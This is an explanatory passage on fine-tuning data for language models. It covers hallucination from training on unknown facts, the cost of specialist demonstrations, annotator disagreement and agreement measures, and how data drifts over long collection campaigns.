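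Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they checked which questions the model could already answer by asking each one with ten different sets of worked examples and collecting 17 answers per set, one greedy and 16 sampled. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every training answer was true, and the test questions were about other facts.

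The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy was usually highest after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the training set and did worse on the test.

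The drop was largest when the training set contained only unknown facts. Test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern across all their training sets with a linear fit:

$$\text{test accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

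Here *K* is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole training set, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown and the model learns every fact in the set, the fit predicts 36.4% accuracy. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, the fit predicts 40.6%. The fit explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on types of question absent from the training data, though with a smaller coefficient (−3.0).

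InstructGPT's SFT models trained for 16 epochs, well past the point where PaLM 2-S did best in these tests. The two cases are too different to compare directly, but the PaLM 2-S result is a reason to check factual accuracy as well as human ratings when deciding how long to train a model.

Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on facts it got right with some sets of worked examples but not others gave 43.6% test accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Demonstrations may therefore help most when they draw out knowledge that the model has but does not produce reliably.

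The researchers also used a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answer to each question about an unknown fact with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary version answered all of them and got 43.0% right. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers fell from 43% to 36%. With longer training, its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%, while the ordinary version's accuracy fell to 38.8%.

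### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. A 2024 study by Kang and colleagues points in a similar direction. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a model answers an unfamiliar question by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses confidently gave names and dates, the model will do the same.

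Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the original effect but proposed a different explanation. They fine-tuned two Qwen models and a Llama model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When trained only on known facts, it stayed at about 96%.

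To see why, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. With a million invented facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by 0 to 4 points when they were codes. The model learned both kinds completely, and both were equally new to it, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two versions with partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for realistic names.

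Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. They describe the model's memory as a table that links a vector for each subject to a vector for its answer. To a first approximation, a training step on a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

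where *η* is the learning rate, *u<sub>y</sub>* and *u<sub>a</sub>* are the vectors for *y* and for the new fact's answer, *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the two *k* vectors represent the subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, because the vectors for the two names are similar. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so it hardly affects the answer. The account predicts which facts will do more damage, but not how much.

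This weakens the guessing explanation without ruling it out, because the two teams' tests cover only part of the question. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. A model could keep all its old facts and still become more likely to invent an answer about an engineer who wasn't in its training data. The "I don't know" experiment shows that the training answers affect whether a model declines such questions.

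Kaplan and colleagues also tested two ways of protecting what the model already knows. One, self-distillation, adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The other updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the rest of the model. For the smallest model, the results were:

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
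|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard SFT | 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |

The loss was smaller on more ordinary training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below the pretrained model's. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the pretrained model's, and evaluators' preference for the answers was about as high as with standard SFT. Models wrote Alpaca's answers, so the result may understate the problem with answers written by human specialists, who probably know more facts that a model has never seen.

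Filtering out facts that the model doesn't know is possible but awkward. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers per question to decide whether the model knew one short fact, and they acknowledge that their method would need changes to work on longer text. A specialist's paragraph may contain both facts that the model knows and facts that it doesn't. According to the same paper, the developers of Llama 3 tried to keep their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

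### What expertise costs and where it pays

The price of a specialist's answer depends mostly on how long the task takes. The clinicians who replied to patients' messages earned about $5 for six minutes' work. A GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation, though Patwardhan and colleagues think such experienced people would charge more.

A specialist could instead start from a model's draft. In GDPval, reviewing a draft took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for an expert who accepts the draft if it is good enough and otherwise does the whole task alone:

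$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)\,H$$

*M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the share of drafts that are good enough, taken to be the model's win rate. The model needs only minutes, so drafts save time if *w* is above roughly *R*/*H*, which is 109/404, or 27%. At GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5%, experts would have been slower than working alone. At GPT-5's 39.0%, they would have been 1.12 times as fast and the work 1.18 times as cheap. The formula ignores partial edits, which would make drafts look better, and serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which would make them look worse.

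Small studies of doctors also suggest that editing drafts saves less effort than expected. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and rated them 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant their own usual standard. They reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything. *Editing with AI* (2025) found that telling a model what to change took doctors less effort than editing the text directly, but occasionally introduced technical errors and ambiguities. The doctors liked the drafts' polished language but often had to make them shorter, simpler and more conversational.

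A generalist with good sources is a third option, and often the cheapest. No published study appears to compare all three on the same prompts, but the causes of error suggest where each would do well. A generalist who looks things up can get the date of the statue's dedication right, or the order of coordinates in a database function. GSM8K's contractors reached a low error rate on school mathematics because other contractors could check the results. A specialist is more useful when the answer depends on knowing which source applies, or when generalists tend to share a misconception, since collecting more demonstrations from them won't correct a shared mistake.

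Suppose, with invented figures, that a generalist's answer costs $5 and a specialist's costs $50. Of 1,000 prompts, 100 are hard, and generalists get 60% of those right while specialists get 90%. On the other 900, generalists get 97% right and specialists 99%. Using specialists for the hard prompts removes 30 errors for an extra $150 each. Using them for the rest removes 18 errors for an extra $2,250 each. To use specialists only for the hard prompts, the developer has to be able to tell which ones those are, and a generalist who holds a common misconception may not notice that a prompt is hard.

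The three options also differ in how many new facts they bring in. Both a specialist and a generalist with sources can add true details that the model never learned. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which a model became less factual after fine-tuning on text that another model had written using retrieved documents. A specialist who edits a draft from the model being trained starts from text the model can already produce, so the result probably contains fewer unfamiliar facts. But the specialist may rely too much on the draft and leave in the model's own mistakes, which training would then reinforce.

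## Why do people disagree about the ideal answer?

Two specialists who both have the facts right can still want different answers to the same prompt. Demonstration campaigns rarely reveal this disagreement because they usually collect one answer per prompt, so most of the evidence comes from comparisons, where several people judge the same pair of responses. People who disagree about which response is better would probably also write different responses, although few studies have tested this.

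### Five sources of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang of the chess experiments) examined two public datasets in which judges compared pairs of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four judges each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The judges disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

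| Cause | Example prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | How do Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots differ? | 20% | 32% |
| Artistic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | What is Schrödinger's cat? | 10% | 10% |
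| Safety | What are acceptable ways to hit a pet? | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | A sum in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | Why are Latinos privileged? | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Find a generator of a multiplicative group | 14% | 24% |

The database prompt is ambiguous because "pretend" can reasonably mean two things. One response was written as a server introducing itself as robust and scalable, while the other showed the server's command line, ready for input.

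Differences in taste were the most common cause of disagreement. For example, the two answers about the necklace were 356 and 53 words long, and a judge could prefer either without thinking the other wrong.

Disagreements over values are harder to settle. Some judges want a model to explain how people physically discipline pets, and others want it to reply that nobody should. Experts also disagree in this way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 model answers to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement was measured by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum.

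The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed three coherent approaches, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 matches neither opinion. But some of the gap between psychiatrists, which reached 1.69 points on a 5-point scale, could come from one grading more strictly than another. The study also can't show how common each approach is, since it had only three raters.

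Guidelines can cause disagreement when their goals conflict. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post ahead of accuracy. One post came from a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A covered more of her worries but stated one that she had not quite expressed. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The order of the list favours A, but the instructions gave no fixed rules for how much inaccuracy a fuller summary could justify.

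Finally, some disagreements come from mistakes. One response to the multiplicative group question mistakenly recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A judge who doesn't know the mathematics might prefer that answer because it reads well, and judges who do know it might disagree about how serious the mistake is.

The percentages in the table are rough. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts without asking the judges, and when three of the researchers classified the same examples, they agreed only moderately. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, which probably explains why it has so many disputes about refusals. Still, in both sets, disputes over length alone were far more common than errors.

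### How often people agree

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who labelled none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, so screening was evidently not necessary for this level of agreement, though the two groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty. In the earlier summarization project, researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time.

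All of these figures measure how often people preferred the same output, not how similarly they would write. They also depend on how hard the comparison is. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

Raw agreement also depends on how many options people have. Two people who guess between two options agree half the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers on an earlier project agreed only about 60% of the time, but they were choosing among four options, where guessing gives 25%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

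$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If guesses are spread evenly across the options, 60% agreement with four options gives 0.35/0.75, or 0.47, and 73% with two options gives 0.23/0.50, or 0.46. The two groups of researchers agreed about equally well once chance is accounted for, although their raw rates differ by 13 points.

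Chance agreement is higher when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that two judges each accept 80% of the answers they review and agree on 80% of them. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement (*p<sub>e</sub>*) is 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of 100 answers, they both accept 70, both reject 10, and split on 20, so when one judge rejects an answer, the other agrees only half the time. If each had accepted 50% and they still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.60. Reviewers of demonstrations probably accept most of them, so a raw agreement rate of 80% may mean little.

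### Why agreement on written answers is harder to define

Two writers almost never produce the same text, so a measure of agreement needs a way of deciding how far apart two texts are. Krippendorff's alpha allows for any such distance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average distance between different people's responses to the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average distance between responses to different items, which estimates the distance expected by chance. Alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, calculated alpha for one set of English translations of Japanese sentences. It was 0.17 with a distance based on shared word sequences, 0.28 with one that counts edits, and 0.45 with one that uses a language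 model to compare meanings. Krippendorff suggested a minimum of 0.667 but didn't expect it to carry over to tasks such as translation.

Braylan and colleagues propose a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of same-item pairs that are closer together than 95% of different-item pairs. For the translations, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. This makes it clearer that the translators mostly agreed, but the result still depends on how distance is measured.

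Disagreement is also harder to measure in demonstrations than in translations, because good answers to a prompt don't have to mean the same thing, as good translations of a sentence should. By most text distances, an answer that dates the statue's dedication to 1868 is almost identical to one that says 1886, while the one-sentence reply is far from the paragraph. To measure disagreement about the ideal answer rather than differences in wording, a campaign could ask each writer whether they would approve the others' answers, and calculate kappa from the approvals.

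### Do the items, the people or the task format cause disagreement?

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task design and the annotators, and notes that they can interact. In a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate these sources by having the same data annotated more than once. They took 720 contexts, each with two model responses, from a public dataset by the AI developer Anthropic. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate course scored each response from 1 to 5, and in a separate session chose the better response of each pair and rated how much better it was. Two people annotated each item in both formats.

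Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily) of 0.48 for scoring and 0.43 for choosing. The annotators differed by three or more points on about 10% of the scores and 13% of the choices, but these were mostly different items. The two sets of contested items overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 for unrelated sets of that size. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

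Another result suggests that many disagreements do not reflect stable opinions. Annotators' choices between two responses matched their own scores 60% of the time. Two annotators using the same format agreed 54% of the time when scoring and 59% when choosing. By kappa, people were only somewhat more consistent with themselves (0.50) than with others (0.38 and 0.40).

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations often record no genuine preference. An annotator who doesn't care which of two answers is better still has to choose one. Giving annotators the same items again some weeks later can test for this. If their answers change at random, there is no opposing view to accommodate.

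The study is a limited guide to professional campaigns. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept the instructions vague and didn't define quality, so more detailed guidelines might have produced less disagreement, or disagreement about different items. With only two people per item, one careless click can make an item look contested.

### Learning an individual's view

Some differences between people are stable but difficult to see in a single text. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. Two annotators might both notice that the sentences share many words, but only one might treat this as enough evidence. A classifier identified the annotator from one judgment and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When given the average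 of 50 judgments and explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then ran SFT separately for each annotator, and this imitated the annotator better than putting examples of their work in the prompt. The imitation improved further when they trained the model to prefer the target annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same item. This preference training treats the other response as valid but less typical of the target annotator, and it requires several people to respond to each item.

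Recording writers' demographic groups is a poor substitute for recording their individual identities. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on about 148,000 ratings in which 2,614 people judged texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of that person's ratings, but a unique identifier for each rater helped much more. Neither helped for people who were not in the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly by identifying individuals with unusual combinations of them.

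### What to do with a contested prompt

Suppose 60% of writers would help to design the game about overthrowing the government and 40% would refuse. With one demonstration per prompt, the answer to each such prompt depends on which writer receives it. A model that learns this mixture and samples at temperature 1 would refuse 40% of the time, a policy that no writer holds, and a user who asked twice would get one refusal and one answer 48% of the time.

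Developers can avoid this by settling the question in the guidelines. A product needs one policy so that users know what to expect and reviewers have something to check against. The 95% agreement among researchers who had discussed their comparisons suggests that discussion settles many disputes, though some researchers may have deferred to a colleague. But a policy imposes some people's preferences on everyone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained InstructGPT to follow the preferences of their labelers, their customers and themselves, and that no system can satisfy everyone at once.

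The policy could avoid choosing a side by telling writers to ask the user for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous, or to answer each likely meaning. But automatic evaluations may penalise a model for following such a rule. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on underspecified prompts, a model acting as judge scored answers that covered several meanings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.94.

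Keeping several answers per prompt makes sense when people disagree over taste and most users would be happy with any of the answers, as with a poem. The model can then keep some of the variety, though each extra answer takes as much work to write as the first. Keeping several answers to the game prompt would make matters worse, because the model would still alternate between helping and refusing.

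Later training may also remove the variety. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diversity can select a single target from several acceptable answers. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when judges had disagreed as when they had agreed. These models were no better than chance at identifying contested pairs. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did moderately better, so a developer could use them to find such pairs and treat them separately.

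A third option is to record whose view each answer states and include that label in the training prompt. The label could name an audience ("for a tourist"), a professional approach or a set of values, and users or companies could then select the one they want. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest training models that can represent the preferences of different groups. This reduces the need for a single policy, but the developer still has to choose a default for users who don't select anything.

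A record of who wrote each demonstration is useful even if the model never sees it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting information about annotators and releasing their individual judgments, partly so that developers can correct the balance afterwards. If a group supplies 20% of the demonstrations but makes up 50% of the users, the developer can weight its answers by 2.5 and everyone else's by 0.625. This only works if the group's writers want the same kind of answers as its users, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that demographic groups are that uniform.

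The easiest way to handle disagreement is to drop the prompt. InstructGPT's contractors skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, which is sensible when nobody can tell what the user wants. Removing the contested items in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data raised the weighted kappa to about 0.7 in both formats. This result is partly circular, because removing the largest disagreements must raise a measure of agreement. It also doesn't show that a model would learn more from the remaining items.

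Evidence from reward models is mixed. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a model trained on low-agreement comparisons matched human ratings of summaries worst on almost every measure. But in the summarization project, leaving out labelers who agreed less with the researchers did not help, and leaving out low-confidence judgments made the reward model less accurate. Contested data may be less informative per item but still worth including.

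Dropping contested prompts from a set of demonstrations also leaves gaps, because users will still send those prompts. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, so a campaign that removed its most contested prompts might have no examples for the cases where a bad answer does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping contested prompts from benchmarks, which is easier to justify because there is no fair way to pick a winner when people disagree.

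The arguments that disagreement is information and that a product needs one policy are partly about different stages of the work. A developer can collect second answers to a sample of prompts, see how the writers split, and then choose a policy knowing how many of them disagree with it. For InstructGPT, collecting second answers to 5% of the training prompts would have added about 640 answers. The remaining conflict is over what the model should do, and there the type of disagreement matters. A single default length does little harm, because a user who wants only the sculptor's name can ask for a shorter answer. Users have much less room to adjust a refusal, so it is more important to know how many writers would have answered.

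## How does the data change over a long collection campaign?

When a developer settles a contested question halfway through a campaign, the data becomes inconsistent in a new way because the earlier demonstrations still follow the old answer. The writers also change over the months. SFT normally shuffles all the demonstrations together, so the model learns the early and late answers as if two groups of writers had produced them. If 40% of the data dates from a period when the guidelines asked for one-line answers, a model that fits the data will give one-line answers 40% of the time at temperature 1.

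The effect is harder to notice when the prompt topics also change over time. If the legal prompts arrived in March and the medical ones in June, the model will learn to answer legal questions in one line and medical questions in a paragraph, even though no guideline asked for that.

### Fatigue and practice

Most of the evidence on fatigue comes from labelling, where people choose from a list of answers. The largest study also covers short pieces of writing. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nearly nine million items that Mechanical Turk workers produced for a collection of annotated images. Some workers wrote descriptions of parts of an image for up to nine months. Others wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers, for up to three. The researchers looked at everyone who had done at least 100 tasks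 and compared the start of each person's time on the job with the end:

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that other workers voted true | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers that other workers voted correct | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checkers' votes that matched the majority | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Distinct word pairs in descriptions | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Distinct word pairs in questions | 60.7% | 54.0% |
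| Seconds per check | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Accuracy barely changed, the checkers got about 25% faster, and the writers repeated themselves slightly more. About 7% of the workers who described images eventually wrote sentences vague enough to fit almost any picture. Other workers still voted these sentences true, so the accuracy figures don't reflect the change.

In a much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell steeply from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Agreement for the whole campaign was 0.76, which by convention counts as excellent but does not show the decline.

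Speed does not explain the drop. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had levelled off. The researchers also found longer runs of identical labels in later batches, which they took as a sign of labelling on autopilot. The evidence for this is weak, since the average run grew only from about 1.4 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Tweets in random order with the dataset's final mix of labels would give an average of about 1.6, so a change in the mix could account for much of the increase.

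The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the gaps grew as university deadlines and the end of the semester approached, so the gaps may have resulted from those pressures rather than caused the disagreement. Near-perfect agreement on tweets that are often ambiguous might also mean that the students sometimes worked side by side, although they had no access to one another's labels.

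Practice increases people's speed more reliably than it improves their work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people marked techniques of social influence in texts and later repeated the task. Their average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could be due to chance. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44.

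These findings apply to people who write demonstrations to varying degrees. Accuracy probably also stays flat on easy prompts. This is less certain on hard ones, because describing part of a photograph needs no research, and a tired writer is likely to look fewer things up. Crowd workers can also stop whenever they are bored, so the ones who stayed for months may be those who tire least, while a contract writer with a weekly quota has to keep going. The loss of variety carries over most directly. A writer who has found an acceptable way to answer has good reason to reuse it, and since SFT trains the model on the writer's own words, the model will learn the template. The fall in agreement is the hardest result to apply, because two writers' responses never match in the first place.

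### Turnover

The average quality of a batch can fall without any writer getting worse. Suppose 20 writers each average 6.0 on a 7-point scale. If ten newcomers who average 5.0 replace ten of them, the batch average falls to 5.5. A manager who sees only that figure might tell the ten remaining writers to take more care, although their work is as good as before.

If everyone writes the same number of responses and *r* is the share of writers replaced, the change in the batch average is

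$$\Delta = (1 - r)\,(\text{change among those who stayed}) + r\,(\text{newcomers' average} - \text{leavers' average})$$

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (5.0 − 6.0) = −0.5. The two parts can also cancel. If the ten who stayed improve to 6.5 and the newcomers average 5.5, the batch average stays at 6.0 and the campaign looks stable, although weaker writers now produce half of its responses.

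A strict quality standard can also change which workers stay. Hata and colleagues accepted work from some checkers only if they got at least 96% of hidden test questions right, and from others if they got at least 70% right. Both groups were about equally accurate, and the strict rule mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their own rating, 200 stopped once their rating fell below 96%. Tightening the standard during a campaign can therefore raise average accuracy by driving people out, and some of them may have been the only workers who knew a subject.

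Training newcomers takes time and money. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that crowd workers who learned to write difficult questions with expert feedback earned about $120 each during six or seven hours of training. Training ten replacements at that rate would cost $1,200, plus the experts' time and the pay of trainees who didn't qualify. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how, in ordinary annotation projects, people who join midway label a small set of items with known answers and managers compare the results. Demonstrations have no single known answer, so reviewers need to score newcomers' responses against those of experienced writers. A few responses from each newcomer may be enough. In Hata and colleagues' data, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy in the last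 tenth of that person's work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average.

### Revised guidelines

InstructGPT is the best-documented case of guidelines that changed during a campaign, but Ouyang and colleagues published neither the successive versions of their instructions nor the dates of the demonstrations. The clearest evidence of change is in the fields that contractors filled in to describe each prompt. These fields changed over the project, so not every prompt has every field. The training prompts have a field for "ambiguous", while the final test prompts have one for "intent unclear". Contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous" and 7.9% of the test prompts as "intent unclear", but nobody can tell whether the two fields measured the same thing.

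The researchers also replaced a question during the project. They had asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Answers to the old and new questions cannot be combined into a single series.

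The order of priorities matters more for what the model learned. Helpfulness came first in training but not in the final evaluations. If a user asks for a risky diet plan, a writer who supplies one is following the training instructions, even though an evaluator who marks a model down for the same answer is following the evaluation instructions. Ouyang and colleagues did not teach refusals during training because the model might have over-generalised and refused harmless requests too.

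*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how quickly new instructions change written data. In this controlled experiment, 99 paid crowd workers read short texts over five weekly rounds and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. One group kept the original instructions. For the other two, linguists studied each week's statements and revised the instructions, banning five to seven more overused words each time and offering bonuses for harder constructions. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chat room.

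In the groups with revised instructions, vocabulary became more varied in later rounds, and the finished data was harder, with models scoring about five points lower on it. Checkers also agreed less about it (kappa of 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.71), probably because harder statements are harder to judge. Yet models trained on it did no better on data from other sources. Parrish and colleagues had a comparison group, so they could attribute the change to the revisions and not to practice. A demonstration campaign normally loses that comparison because it revises the guidelines for everyone at once. It could keep a comparison group by leaving a few writers on the old version for one more batch.

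### Criteria drift

Managers often revise guidelines because they have only just discovered what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine professionals with experience building products on language models use a tool for checking a model's outputs. In most sessions, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to set criteria and mark outputs as good or bad while thinking aloud.

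Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Some wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with previous grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria, so nobody can write complete criteria in advance.

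The study is small, and each session lasted only about an hour. Later work casts doubt on how much of the change is an improvement. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. Afterwards they were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some earlier themes became rarer, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. The paper leaves open whether this is drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. The same doubt applies when one bad batch in a campaign prompts a new rule, because the rule may not suit other batches.

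Standards seem steadier once people have a fixed list of criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on eight set dimensions and for overall quality, twice, typically about three weeks apart. The team secretly included one human-written idea in both rounds. Its average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true shift may be zero. Individual scores moved far more, and a single person's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that their opinion had changed. The weight people gave each dimension stayed stable. These results look more like noise around a steady standard than criteria drift, which may be mostly a problem of a campaign's first weeks. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone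 should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, and a trial batch serves the same purpose for guidelines.

### Detecting drift with anchor prompts

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies for drift in people's comparisons. For demonstrations, the calibration task can be a set of anchor prompts for which writers produce new responses in every batch. Before the campaign starts, the developer picks 50 prompts that match the expected mix of subjects and difficulty, then hides them among the ordinary prompts in each monthly batch. Over 12 batches, 20 writers would answer 30 anchors each, so no writer needs to see the same prompt twice. Reviewers score the responses, and the developer compares the average scores across batches.

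If scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the difference between two batches has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{50} + \frac{1.0^2}{50}} = 0.2$$

so a difference of about 0.4 is unlikely to be chance. This is the smallest difference that stands out, and the test will not always catch a real shift of that size. If quality has truly fallen by 0.4, the measured drop will exceed 0.4 only about half the time. To catch a shift of 0.4 four times out of five, the developer needs about 100 anchors. Because the prompts are the same in every batch, the developer can also subtract the scores prompt by prompt, which removes differences in difficulty. If those account for half the variance, the standard error falls to 0.14 and a shift of 0.28 stands out with the original 50.

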